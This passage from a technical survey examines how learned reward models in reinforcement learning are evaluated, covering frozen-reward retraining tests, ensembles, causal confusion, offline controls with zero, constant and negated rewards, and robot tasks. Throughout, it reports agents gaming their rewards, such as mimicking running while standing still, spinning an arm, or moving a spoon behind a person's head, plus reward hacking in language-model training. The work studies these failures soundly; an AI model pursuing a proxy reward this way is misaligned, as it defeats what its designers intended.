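| GenRL | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GenRL with predicted steps | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| FOUNDER with similarity to the goal | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

FOUNDER scored best on every measure except recall, on which one rival scored higher. The version that rewarded similarity to the goal state was worst on every measure and produced the worst agents. In walking and running tasks, these agents learned to look like a runner while staying in the same place. They did well early in training, but later their true return fell as their learned return rose. The precision of this reward was zero on all five walking and running tasks.

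Results on individual tasks support the argument for precision. When the two-legged Cheetah had to run, WM-CLIP's reward had a correlation of 0.80 and a recall of 1, but its precision was 0.57 and the agent's true return was 0.51. FOUNDER's reward had a lower correlation (0.61) and recall (0.52), but its precision was 1 and the agent's true return was 0.81. On a standing task, FOUNDER's reward had a correlation of −0.11 and a recall of 0.02, yet the agent did as well as an expert.

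Higher precision does not always mean a better agent. GenRL produced better agents than WM-CLIP on average, despite lower precision and higher regret. When a humanoid figure called Stickman had to walk, GenRL's reward had a correlation of −0.46, a precision of 0.43 and one of the highest regrets, but its agent reached 0.83. The measures therefore identified the best and worst rewards but did not reliably rank those in between. A precision of 1 is also weak evidence if recall is 2 percent, because it then depends on very few trajectories.

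### Correlation on held-out behaviour

Researchers often report the correlation between learned and true rewards on data held out from the reward model's training, which shows whether the model generalizes. This correlation does not reliably predict how well an agent will do. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, then froze the models and trained agents on them with PPO. Across ten environments, they found no strong relationship between the correlation and the agents' true return. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, but the agents did poorly. In Humanoid, the correlations were lower, and some agents came close to the expert.

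The Humanoid result does not prove that a learned reward is good when it correlates only weakly with the true reward. An episode ends when the robot falls, so a mostly positive reward may teach the agent to keep the robot upright, whatever else the reward model has learned. Metz and colleagues did not train an agent on a constant positive reward, which would have shown how much of the return came from this effect.

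The correlation can also be high because the data mix very good and very bad behaviour. Suppose half the held-out trajectories come from beginners, with true returns around 0, and half from experts, with true returns around 100. Within each group, the true returns have a standard deviation of 10. The reward model predicts 0 for beginners and 100 for experts, plus random noise that is unrelated to the true return and has a standard deviation of 10. The correlation over all trajectories is 2,500 / 2,600 = 0.96, but among the experts alone it is zero. An agent could use this reward to get from beginner to expert level, but not to improve further. Reporting the correlation separately for good trajectories would reveal the problem.

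Correlation also ignores the size of the differences between rewards, which affects how fast an agent learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared reward models for policy-gradient training. One model ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave the starting policy's outputs nearly equal rewards. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. With a less accurate model, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall because of reward hacking. A value-based agent has a similar difficulty when the differences between rewards are smaller than the estimation errors of its Q-function.

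Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judge a reward by how it ranks trajectories. They want rewards that agree with the designer, whether or not a particular algorithm can learn from them. They consider the ranking a strong measure only if the set of trajectories is large and diverse enough. In the Atari experiments, a successful agent's trajectories did not meet this condition. New agents trained on the frozen reward models for Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye produced the trajectories that exposed the models' faults.

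## New agents and changed environments as tests of a fixed reward

In Atari games, new agents trained from scratch on a frozen reward model sometimes hacked it, even though it had worked well for the original agent. This test matters if engineers want to reuse the reward model, for example with a better learner or in a different building. If they only need the agent that trained alongside the reward model, they can keep that agent and discard the model.

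### How a reward can teach one agent and fail the next

An agent that trains alongside its reward model learns from a series of versions, while a new agent trains only on the final one. Suppose a simulated robot learns to run. The early comparisons show it lying and crawling, and most of the later ones show faster and slower running. The final reward model might give 0.9 for fast running, 0.8 for slow running, 0.4 for lying still and 0.3 for crawling. It wrongly scores lying still above crawling, but the original agent learned to get up under an earlier version and now only runs. A new agent starts on the ground, where every attempt to crawl lowers its reward. It may never get up, even though fast running still has the highest reward.

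A new agent can also find behaviour whose learned reward is too high. If rolling on its back has a learned reward of 1.2 because no labeller ever saw it, an agent that discovers this behaviour will keep rolling. The original agent might have discovered it too, but new labels could then have corrected the reward. The learned return stays low for an agent that never gets up and becomes high for one that keeps rolling, so it can be used to distinguish the two failures.

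A reward model that is accurate only in a small region can be an advantage for the original agent. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained PEBBLE agents to cross a square and reach a goal. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement often showed places the current policy no longer visited. The agent did considerably better when the program chose only recent clips. In locomotion tasks, taking 20 or 50 percent of the clips from the whole replay buffer made the agents worse again. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend labeling clips from states the current policy visits. This is good advice for training one agent, but it leaves fewer labels for the states a new agent will visit.

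### More training between labels

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the frozen-reward test with value-based learners in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained SAC agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Each run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. A script picked the preferred clip in each pair at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the true reward. The program relabelled the replay buffer as PEBBLE does but left out PEBBLE's exploratory phase.

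The experiment varied how long the agent trained between rounds while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The agent trained for about 20,000 steps per round with a budget of 1 million steps, and about 160,000 with a budget of 8 million. For each budget, McKinney and colleagues ran reward learning ten times, froze the ten reward models and trained five new SAC agents on each.

A larger budget raised the true return of the original agents but lowered that of the new ones. Judging the rewards by the original agents would therefore have led to choosing the worse rewards. Episode length cannot explain the result, because it is fixed in HalfCheetah. But the 50 new agents per budget share only ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent agents would.

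The labelled clips probably explain this result. In an example run with the 8-million budget, most clips showed behaviour with a high true reward, while the clips from a 1-million run covered the range from poor to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to a new agent, which starts by moving at random. A more direct test would keep the budget fixed and add comparisons of poor behaviour.

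The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach a corner. The new agents did slightly better than the original ones, and more training did not harm them, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues think a gradual decline is unlikely in such a simple task. In their view, either the original agent finds the best policy for each version of the reward, so a new agent performs the same, or it explores too little and reward learning fails completely.

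### When an ensemble helps

A second grid, of 20 by 20 squares, shows how a new agent can exploit an error. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inner and an outer room. The agent earns its true reward by staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so few labelled clips showed the outer room, and the reward model's outputs for that room were almost arbitrary.

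McKinney and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training new agents by trial and error, so any failure had to come from the reward rather than from a poor learner. With a single network as the reward model, some of these policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many scored close to zero. With an ensemble that averaged five networks, every policy did at least as well as the original agent. The ensemble hardly changed the performance of the original agents, so its benefit appeared only when new policies were computed from the frozen rewards.

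Averaging helps because networks trained separately tend to make different errors where they have no data. Suppose the rewards of 200 unvisited squares have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is then about 2.7 on average. If five networks make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and the largest error falls to about 1.2. But if the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is √(0.8 + 0.2/5) ≈ 0.92, and the largest error is still about 2.5.

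Experiments with language models show that shared errors limit ensembles of reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in their final training, but some hacks remained with both kinds because all the members made similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that different random seeds, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors in the outputs that optimisation reaches. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models judged another model's answers to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single model's, but with extended training it kept rising while accuracy fell.

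An ensemble therefore works best against arbitrary errors in places without data, as in the two-room grid. It cannot correct mistakes in the labels or supply an input that every member lacks.

### New seeds, longer training and other learners

Repeating the test with new seeds shows how often the reward leads to a good agent. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) fitted reward models by regression to data without reward hacking, then froze them. They used these models to train double DQN agents in four grid tasks and TD3 agents in three robot tasks, with ten runs per task. The agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including Ant. In one Ant run, however, the agent exploited errors in the reward model, and its predicted return rose far above any achievable true return while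 its true return collapsed.

That single run had little effect on the average. If one run in ten fails like this, a study with three seeds has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of including no such run, so reporting the worst run as well as the mean is useful. These agents also kept their networks and replay buffers from earlier training, so the results show how value-based learners can behave with a frozen reward, but not how an agent starting from scratch would behave.

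Longer training tests whether the reward holds up when an agent optimises it harder. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested both new seeds and longer training. Their agents used PPO, which is not value-based. Their method, PBRR, starts with a flawed reward written by a person and adds a learned correction g:

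repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then trains the correction network on all the comparisons so far, with a penalty for corrections that differ from zero. The penalty applies to both trajectories if the written reward ranked the pair correctly, but only to the better one if it ranked them wrongly, so in that case the network mainly learns to lower the reward of the worse one.

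The written rewards had serious faults. In a traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed, so the automated cars blocked a slip road to stop other vehicles from joining the motorway. In a pandemic simulation, the reward left out the political damage from lockdowns. In the glucose task, the reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues froze the repaired rewards and trained new agents with three seeds per task. All three rewards produced nearly optimal agents. Training for longer than in the repair phase improved results in the pandemic task and did no harm in the traffic task, but performance in the glucose task eventually declined, a decline that appeared only after the original number of steps.

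The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but the number of steps only roughly measures how hard an agent optimises. A more efficient learner might find the faults in the glucose reward in fewer steps.

The repaired rewards may have kept working when new agents were trained on them because PBRR trains a new policy after every change to the reward, so its comparisons already include the behaviour of newly trained agents. The written formula may also give sensible rewards where there are no labels. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

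Training a different learner on the same reward tests whether the reward worked only because the original learner was too weak, or explored too little, to find its faults. The two-room grid experiment took this to the extreme by computing a nearly optimal policy. This is impossible in larger environments, but engineers could train TD3 on a reward learned with SAC, or use a larger network. They would also need to train the new learner on the true reward, because a low score might otherwise only mean that the learner is bad at the task.

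### Failures that a success rate hides

A frozen-reward test can miss a fault if it measures only how often the agent succeeds. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to improve robot policies with frozen reward models that judge camera images. In a simulated task where the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, training on a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent. It also raised the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance, so the larger increase in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer came from its reward.

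Training can make the agent open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often, because these outcomes replace attempts that open neither. When training penalises departures from the initial policy, each outcome's frequency under the best policy is its initial frequency multiplied by exp(score / β), rescaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the initial policy opens the right drawer in 20 percent of attempts, the wrong one in 15 percent and neither in 65 percent, with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the new frequencies are 37, 27 and 36 percent.

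Researchers can use this calculation before training because it needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores. In a stacking task, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three block arrangements would lead to more stacking of the wrong block, and the rate in that arrangement rose from 20 to 69 percent.

### Causal confusion

A reward model can predict nearly every comparison correctly and still produce a bad agent because it relies on the wrong features. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in simulated robots. Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that accompanies the true cause in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens in a reward model.

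To produce varied behaviour, Tien and colleagues replaced between 0 and 100 percent of an expert agent's actions with random ones. They recorded 324 trajectories and labelled all 52,326 pairs by the true reward. A separate set of 60 trajectories provided 1,770 test pairs. They then fixed the reward model and trained new agents on it for a million steps, using SAC for Reacher and PPO for two tasks in which a robot helps a person. The table gives averages over three seeds.

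| Task | Test accuracy | Agent's training reward | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | learned | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | 96.6% | true | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | true | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | learned | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | true | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

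In every task, the bad agent had a higher learned return than the good one, so the problem was the reward model, not a failure to maximise the learned reward. In HalfCheetah, the same check showed that the learner had failed instead. With the largest set of comparisons, the agent trained on the learned reward had a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the agent trained on the true reward. Its learned return was also lower, at 191 against 816, so the reward model had ranked the two agents correctly.

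The Reacher agent spun its arm as fast as it could instead of reaching for the target. Speed and true reward had a slight positive correlation in the training data, and the spinning agent moved much faster than anything in those data. Removing the inputs that the true reward does not depend on, such as the joint speeds, greatly improved the agent.

The same fix did not help with feeding, where the error involved a relevant input. In the recordings, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance to the mouth predicted the reward almost as well as the absolute distance. The new agent learned to make the signed distance negative by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

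A missing input can also cause confusion. In another version of the feeding task, the reward model could not observe the food, and the agent spilled the food and then brought the empty spoon to the mouth. The agent succeeded in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 97 percent when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. An agent trained on the true reward with the same input missing succeeded in 99 percent, so the missing information had harmed the reward model and not the agent's ability to act.

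Test accuracy predicted these failures poorly. When the script made some mistakes, one reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5 percent led to worse agents than another with 98.5 percent. The EPIC distance again depended on the choice of data. In the feeding task, the distance to the true reward on the original data was 0.136 for a reward model trained on noisy labels and 0.165 for one trained on perfect labels. On data from agents trained on the rewards, the order reversed, with a distance of 0.164 for the noisy-label model and 0.130 for the perfect-label model.

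Tien and colleagues also tried to keep agents close to the training data by subtracting a penalty that a discriminator calculated. The agents appeared to exploit errors in the discriminator as well, and performance got even worse. Fifty rounds of new comparisons with the latest agent didn't solve the problem either, so new labels are not always enough, even though they prevented lasting reward hacking in the Atari experiments.

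### Looking inside the reward model

A saliency map shows which inputs affect a network's output. One way to make one is to calculate the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input, which measures how much the reward would change if that input changed slightly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied this method to a reward model trained by regression on an expert's transitions in a small grid. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The goal was in one of two corners, and the agent covered it on arrival.

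Computing the true reward requires finding the goal in the old state and checking whether the agent covers it in the new one. The saliency map showed that the reward model made little use of the old state. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned the simpler rule of outputting 0 if a goal is visible in the new state and 1 otherwise. They tested this with artificial transitions. When they removed the goal, the model's output was close to 1 instead of the correct 0. When the agent reached one of two goals, the output was close to 0 instead of the correct 1, because the other goal was still visible.

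They then put goals in both corners permanently and trained new PPO agents on the old reward model. Its output was now about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The agents still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, because the learned reward was higher at a goal than elsewhere. The paper also describes how the learned reward would fail completely if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals. The learned reward would be high as soon as the agent touched the object, while the true return would be zero.

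Saliency maps are therefore useful for finding possible faults, but they don't show which ones will affect an agent. Rescaling the reward changes every gradient harmlessly, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can completely change the policy. A small gradient can also be misleading if the agent can change that input a lot. Tien and colleagues found only a small positive gradient for joint speed in Reacher, but spinning increased the speed so much that it had a large effect on the return, so they examined each input's range alongside its gradient.

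Michaud and colleagues found that their reward model for the Atari game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display. With the display, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 712, while one trained on the true reward scored 1,746. Removing the display made the model's output much noisier, but a new agent trained on that output still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward was clearly worse than the true one in both versions, but it was still of some use without its main input.

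### Training again in a changed environment

Changing the environment tests whether a learned reward describes the task or only features of the environment where it was learned. The agent has to be retrained after the change, because an old agent's failure is little evidence about the reward. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so even agents given the correct reward can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin, and may miss it if it moves. Training another agent on the true reward in the changed environment shows what score is possible there, as in the EPIC experiment with the moved wall.

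Opryshko and colleagues tested frozen reward models in a changed grid environment. In one task, the shortest path to a goal crosses a forbidden square. The reward models learned only from episodes in which a supervisor was present and crossing the square brought a penalty. They had to extrapolate when agents then trained in a version where the supervisor was absent half the time. The true reward penalised crossing whether or not the supervisor was present. Nine of the ten agents trained on a frozen reward model did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward.

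A single changed environment can miss such a gap, as the grid with two goals shows. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore evaluates each learned reward under 1,000 new sets of rules for how actions change the state. This gives a much better estimate of how well the reward works under that type of change. But these random changes to the rules would not add an object that removes the goals, so someone still has to think of that possibility and include it in the test.

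## Offline experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

Trying out new behaviour can be dangerous or expensive, for example with patients or heavy machines, so researchers often use offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents only on recorded data. A reward model is easy to use here because it can compute a reward for every recorded transition before training starts. However, offline agents sometimes perform well even when trained on meaningless rewards. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is accurate, unless researchers also train agents on deliberately wrong rewards for comparison.

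### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline agent never acts in the environment during training. Ordinary Q-learning often fails in this setting because the maximum in its target favours overestimated actions, including ones that nobody tried in that state, and the agent cannot try those actions to correct its estimates.

Offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to anything the data do not cover. Suppose a recorded action is worth 5 and the network estimates a value of 8 for an unrecorded one. Ordinary Q-learning chooses the unrecorded action, but a pessimistic learner that subtracts 10 from the values of unrecorded actions chooses the recorded one.

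Algorithms differ in how they do this. CQL lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data, while BCQ and BEAR keep the policy close to the recorded actions. AWR imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to high returns. AWR learns state values but no Q-function, so it is not value-based in the way DQN and SAC are.

Pessimism steers the agent towards recorded behaviour regardless of the reward. If most of that behaviour is good, the agent may do well even when the reward model has learned nothing.

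### Zero and constant rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) measured this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using 17 datasets from D4RL, a popular collection for offline reinforcement learning. They trained agents with AWR, BCQ, BEAR and CQL on the true reward, a reward of zero everywhere, and a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. The table gives true returns for AWR and CQL, averaged over three runs. "Medium" robot recordings come from a partly trained agent, and "replay" recordings contain everything such an agent did while learning.

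| Dataset | AWR, true | AWR, constant | AWR, zero | CQL, true | CQL, constant | CQL, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | 5,547 | 5,130 | 5,037 |
| HalfCheetah, medium replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 1,710 | 2,205 | 2,099 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 919 | 904 | 2,093 |
| Maze2D, small | 104 | 57 | 55 | 83 | 46 | 38 |
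| Maze2D, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 108 | 34 | 20 |

On the medium HalfCheetah data, replacing the true reward with zero lowered the AWR agent's return by only 5 percent. On both Hopper datasets, training with the constant reward gave slightly higher returns than training with the true one.

In the mazes, the wrong rewards lowered scores a great deal. A policy that acts at random scores 50 in the small maze and 45 in the medium one, and the agents with wrong rewards did little better than that, or worse. The recordings show a ball travelling to one random place after another, while the true reward depends on the distance to a single goal. Nothing in the recordings distinguishes that goal from other places, so the agent needs the reward to find it.

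Whether a dataset is a good test of a learned reward can also depend on the algorithm. On the HalfCheetah replay data, a zero reward lowered AWR's return by 7 percent, but CQL's return fell to −512, well below the −286 of a random policy.

 A dataset can therefore be a good test of a learned reward with one algorithm and a poor one with another.

### How the end of an episode gives information away

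AWR shows why zero and constant rewards can have different effects. It gives each recorded action the weight

exp((R − V(s)) / β)

Here R is the return that followed the action, V(s) is the estimated value of the state, and β sets how strongly returns affect the weights. If every reward is zero, R and V(s) are both zero and every weight is 1. Shin and colleagues point out that AWR then becomes behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions.

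A constant reward has the same effect if all episodes last equally long. If some end early, the return depends on how many steps remain. Suppose the reward is 1 per step, γ = 0.99, and two recorded actions in the same state led to 10 and 100 further steps. Their returns are 9.6 and 63.4, so with β = 20 the second action gets almost 15 times the weight of the first. In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, this weighting teaches the agent to stay upright. With AWR, the constant reward did better than the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, as expected from this explanation.

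### Choosing tasks that depend on the reward

To find suitable tasks, Shin and colleagues calculated how much of the agent's performance depends on the true reward:

loss = (true − best alternative) / (true − worst alternative)

"True" is the return of the agent trained on the true reward. The alternatives are the agents trained on the constant and zero rewards, and a random policy. A negative loss counts as zero. With AWR, the loss is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 87 percent, in the small maze and zero on the medium Hopper data.

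They kept five tasks with a loss of about 20 percent or more: the two mazes, a traffic simulation, HalfCheetah with random recordings, and a kitchen task. The kitchen task is a doubtful choice, because its returns were only 0.2 to 0.3 and three runs cannot reliably tell them apart. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), calculated the loss by dividing by the size of the true-reward agent's return instead. That gave the random HalfCheetah data a loss of 539 percent, because the return was close to zero.

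On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained with the true reward scores 100, a reward learned from at most 15 comparisons scored 93.5 in the small maze, where the constant reward scored 13. On the medium Hopper data, a learned reward scored 93.6 but the constant reward scored 104, so only the maze result is evidence that the reward model learned something useful.

Shin and colleagues also trained agents with opposite goals on the same dataset. They recorded 1,000 episodes, each 200 steps long, of a cart with an attached pole moving at random. They used these recordings to train one agent to swing the pole clockwise and another to swing it anticlockwise, with a different learned reward for each. Each behaviour occurred for about 72 steps per episode in the recordings, compared with 128 and 190 steps for the trained agents. A bias in the data towards one direction could not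 explain an improvement in both.

### Random and negated rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained agents on the negative of the true reward. They also used a zero reward and a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each transition. Their experiments covered about 16,000 agents on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. They tested four algorithms that learn a Q-function (ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL) and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past states, past actions and a desired return.

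The next table shows results for ATAC, averaged over ten runs. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Behavioural cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
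| Walker2d, expert | 107 | 108 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 108 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the medium Hopper data, agents trained with each of the three wrong rewards outperformed agents trained with the true reward. They also scored far higher than behavioural cloning, so they did more than copy the recordings. They succeeded even when the reward penalised the intended behaviour, whereas online agents can succeed with an uninformative reward if its sign favours the right behaviour.

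### From pessimism to good behaviour

Li and colleagues explain this in two steps. First, pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay within the data for as long as possible, which they call a survival instinct. Suppose the negated rewards lie between −1 and 0 and γ = 0.99. Behaviour that stays within the data forever has a return of at least −100. If the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to any uncovered state, leaving the data immediately is worse than any behaviour that stays within it, whatever the rewards are in that range.

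Second, people often collect data in a way that lets only good behaviour continue for long. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the agent can stay within the data only by remaining upright. Episodes in the medium recordings lasted 457 steps on average, while the ATAC agents with wrong rewards stayed up for more than 997 of the 1,000 steps allowed.

A small grid with a key and some lava shows both steps. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. Recordings ended immediately if the agent touched the lava, and at a time limit if it reached neither the lava nor the key. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Li and colleagues trained agents on these recordings with PEVI, an algorithm that starts from the lowest possible values and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action recorded n times. All three wrong rewards led to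 the same policy, which reached the key, whereas behavioural cloning failed.

A simplified calculation shows why the negated reward works. Suppose the agent plans 20 steps ahead and counts −1 for every step without data:

- A path that touches the lava on step 5 earns +1, followed by 15 steps without data, for a total of −14.
- A path that wanders until a time limit of 12 steps earns 0, followed by 8 steps without data, for a total of −8.
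- A path that reaches the key earns −1 once and then stays within the data, for a total of −1.

The agent goes to the key because the data covers that whole path. Behavioural cloning only copies the action people recorded in the current state, so it can lead the agent towards states the data doesn't cover.

### The theorem and its conditions

Li and colleagues prove that an offline agent can learn nearly the best policy from any reward in a given set, even if the set does not contain the true reward. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem requires that:

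- the recordings cover everything the best policy does;
- the algorithm is pessimistic enough;
- the data have a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and maximises the wrong reward there has a true return within ε of the best policy's.

If J is the true return, π* the best policy and π̂ the learned one, then with high probability

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι)

The term ι shrinks as the dataset and the pessimism grow, and O(ι) means at most a constant times ι. Under the theorem, the learned policy also has at most about an ι chance of leaving the data.

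The theorem depends mostly on its third condition, which comes close to assuming that wrong rewards are harmless within the data. The theorem is useful because it shows when they can be harmless. Data from an optimal expert always meet the condition, because a policy that stays within the data acts like the expert. Data in which longer episodes are better can also meet it, even if a poor policy produced the data.

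If agents stay within the data, removing unsafe transitions from it should make them safe. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark. ATAC agents kept within the cost limit on nine of them but exceeded it severely on others, especially in tasks that required moving in circles. Real algorithms therefore stay within the data only approximately.

### Where the effect disappears

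HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so good behaviour does not produce longer recordings. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavioural cloning. The problem was clearest with the combined medium and expert data, where the score fell from 92 to between 41 and 46. An agent can stay within these data by running well or badly, so it needs a reward to choose between them.

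Varied data also weaken the effect. The Hopper replay data contain many ways of staying upright, and agents trained on the negated reward scored less than half as much as those trained on the true one. Varied data allow a better policy if the reward is correct, but they also make the agent more dependent on the reward. The data can also be biased against the behaviour the designer wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce it.

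The results depend on how researchers treat the ends of episodes. Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which Hopper and Walker2d fall before training on wrong rewards. Otherwise an agent could fall and still stay within the data, because the data would include a final state where it could remain. On the medium Walker2d data, removing these transitions also cut CQL's score with the true reward from 81 to 2. Its score with a zero reward was also 2, so the wrong reward does not explain that failure.

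They also used the true score to choose each algorithm's settings separately for every dataset and reward. The wrong-reward results therefore show what an agent can achieve when tuned using the true reward. These results are a demanding baseline for a learned reward, but an engineer without a true reward could not tune an agent this way.

### Which wrong rewards to report

Li and colleagues recommend training offline agents on wrong rewards as well as the true one. For a study of learned rewards, the results above suggest reporting at least three:

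- A zero reward shows how well the agent does from the data and pessimism alone.
- A constant reward shows how much the agent gains from the lengths of episodes. Both a positive and a negative constant are worth testing, because they favour opposite lengths.
- A negated reward shows whether the agent responds to the reward at all. If it does as well as the true reward, the dataset cannot test a reward model with that algorithm.

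A random reward between 0 and 1 averages 0.5 everywhere, so it resembles a positive constant with noise and adds less to these experiments than it seems to.

For a fair comparison, all the agents need the same data, treatment of episode endings and amount of tuning. We can then judge the learned reward by how much it closes the performance gap between the best wrong reward and the true one. In the small maze, it closes (93.5 − 13) / (100 − 13), or about 93 percent, of the gap. On the medium Hopper data, there is no gap between the best wrong reward and the true one.

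A learned reward that clearly beats these controls has passed only a limited test. Pessimism keeps the agent away from states the data do not cover, where reward models tend to make their worst errors. An online agent might find those errors, so offline success does not replace training a new online agent on the frozen reward.

### Controls in offline preference learning

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) observed that most papers on offline learning from preferences had used D4RL despite these problems. They built new datasets from simulated robot tasks and checked them with zero, random and negated rewards.

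*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted these datasets because random and constant rewards fail on them. Its main results include agents trained on the true reward but none trained on a wrong one. With an ordinary reward model learned from 500 comparisons, the agent opened a drawer in 98 percent of attempts, against 100 percent with the true reward. A zero-reward agent would show how much of that success came from the reward model. In a task with a button behind a wall, the agent with the ordinary reward model succeeded in only 0.3 percent of attempts, so that algorithm clearly does not solve the task from the data alone. The paper's new method reached 64 percent, but it has its own form of pessimism, which raises the values of recorded actions relative to the policy's own. The difference between AWR and CQL shows that a dataset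 that requires a correct reward with one algorithm may not require it with another.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) evaluates learned rewards by their correlation with the true reward and by comparing the returns of agents trained on them with those of an agent trained on the true reward. It also flips 10, 20 or 40 percent of the preference labels. If an agent's return hardly changes when labels are flipped, the reward model may be robust to the errors, or agents may perform well on that dataset even with a poor reward. Training an agent with every reward set to zero can distinguish these explanations. The correlation also helps because it does not depend on the agent.

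Another approach is to choose data with less bias. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) trains on 2,000 preference pairs and uses data from ExORL, which agents collected by exploring without a task reward. Staying within these data should therefore give the agent little help with the task. That makes success with a learned reward more informative, but measuring the remaining bias still requires training agents on wrong rewards.

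## Robots, where no true reward can be computed

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can compute the true reward at each step. A physical robot has only camera images and readings from its own joints, and neither directly measures task success, such as how well a cable sits in its clip. Researchers therefore usually train a reward model on images. To find out whether the robot has learned the task, they run it many times and count the successes.

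### Counting successes

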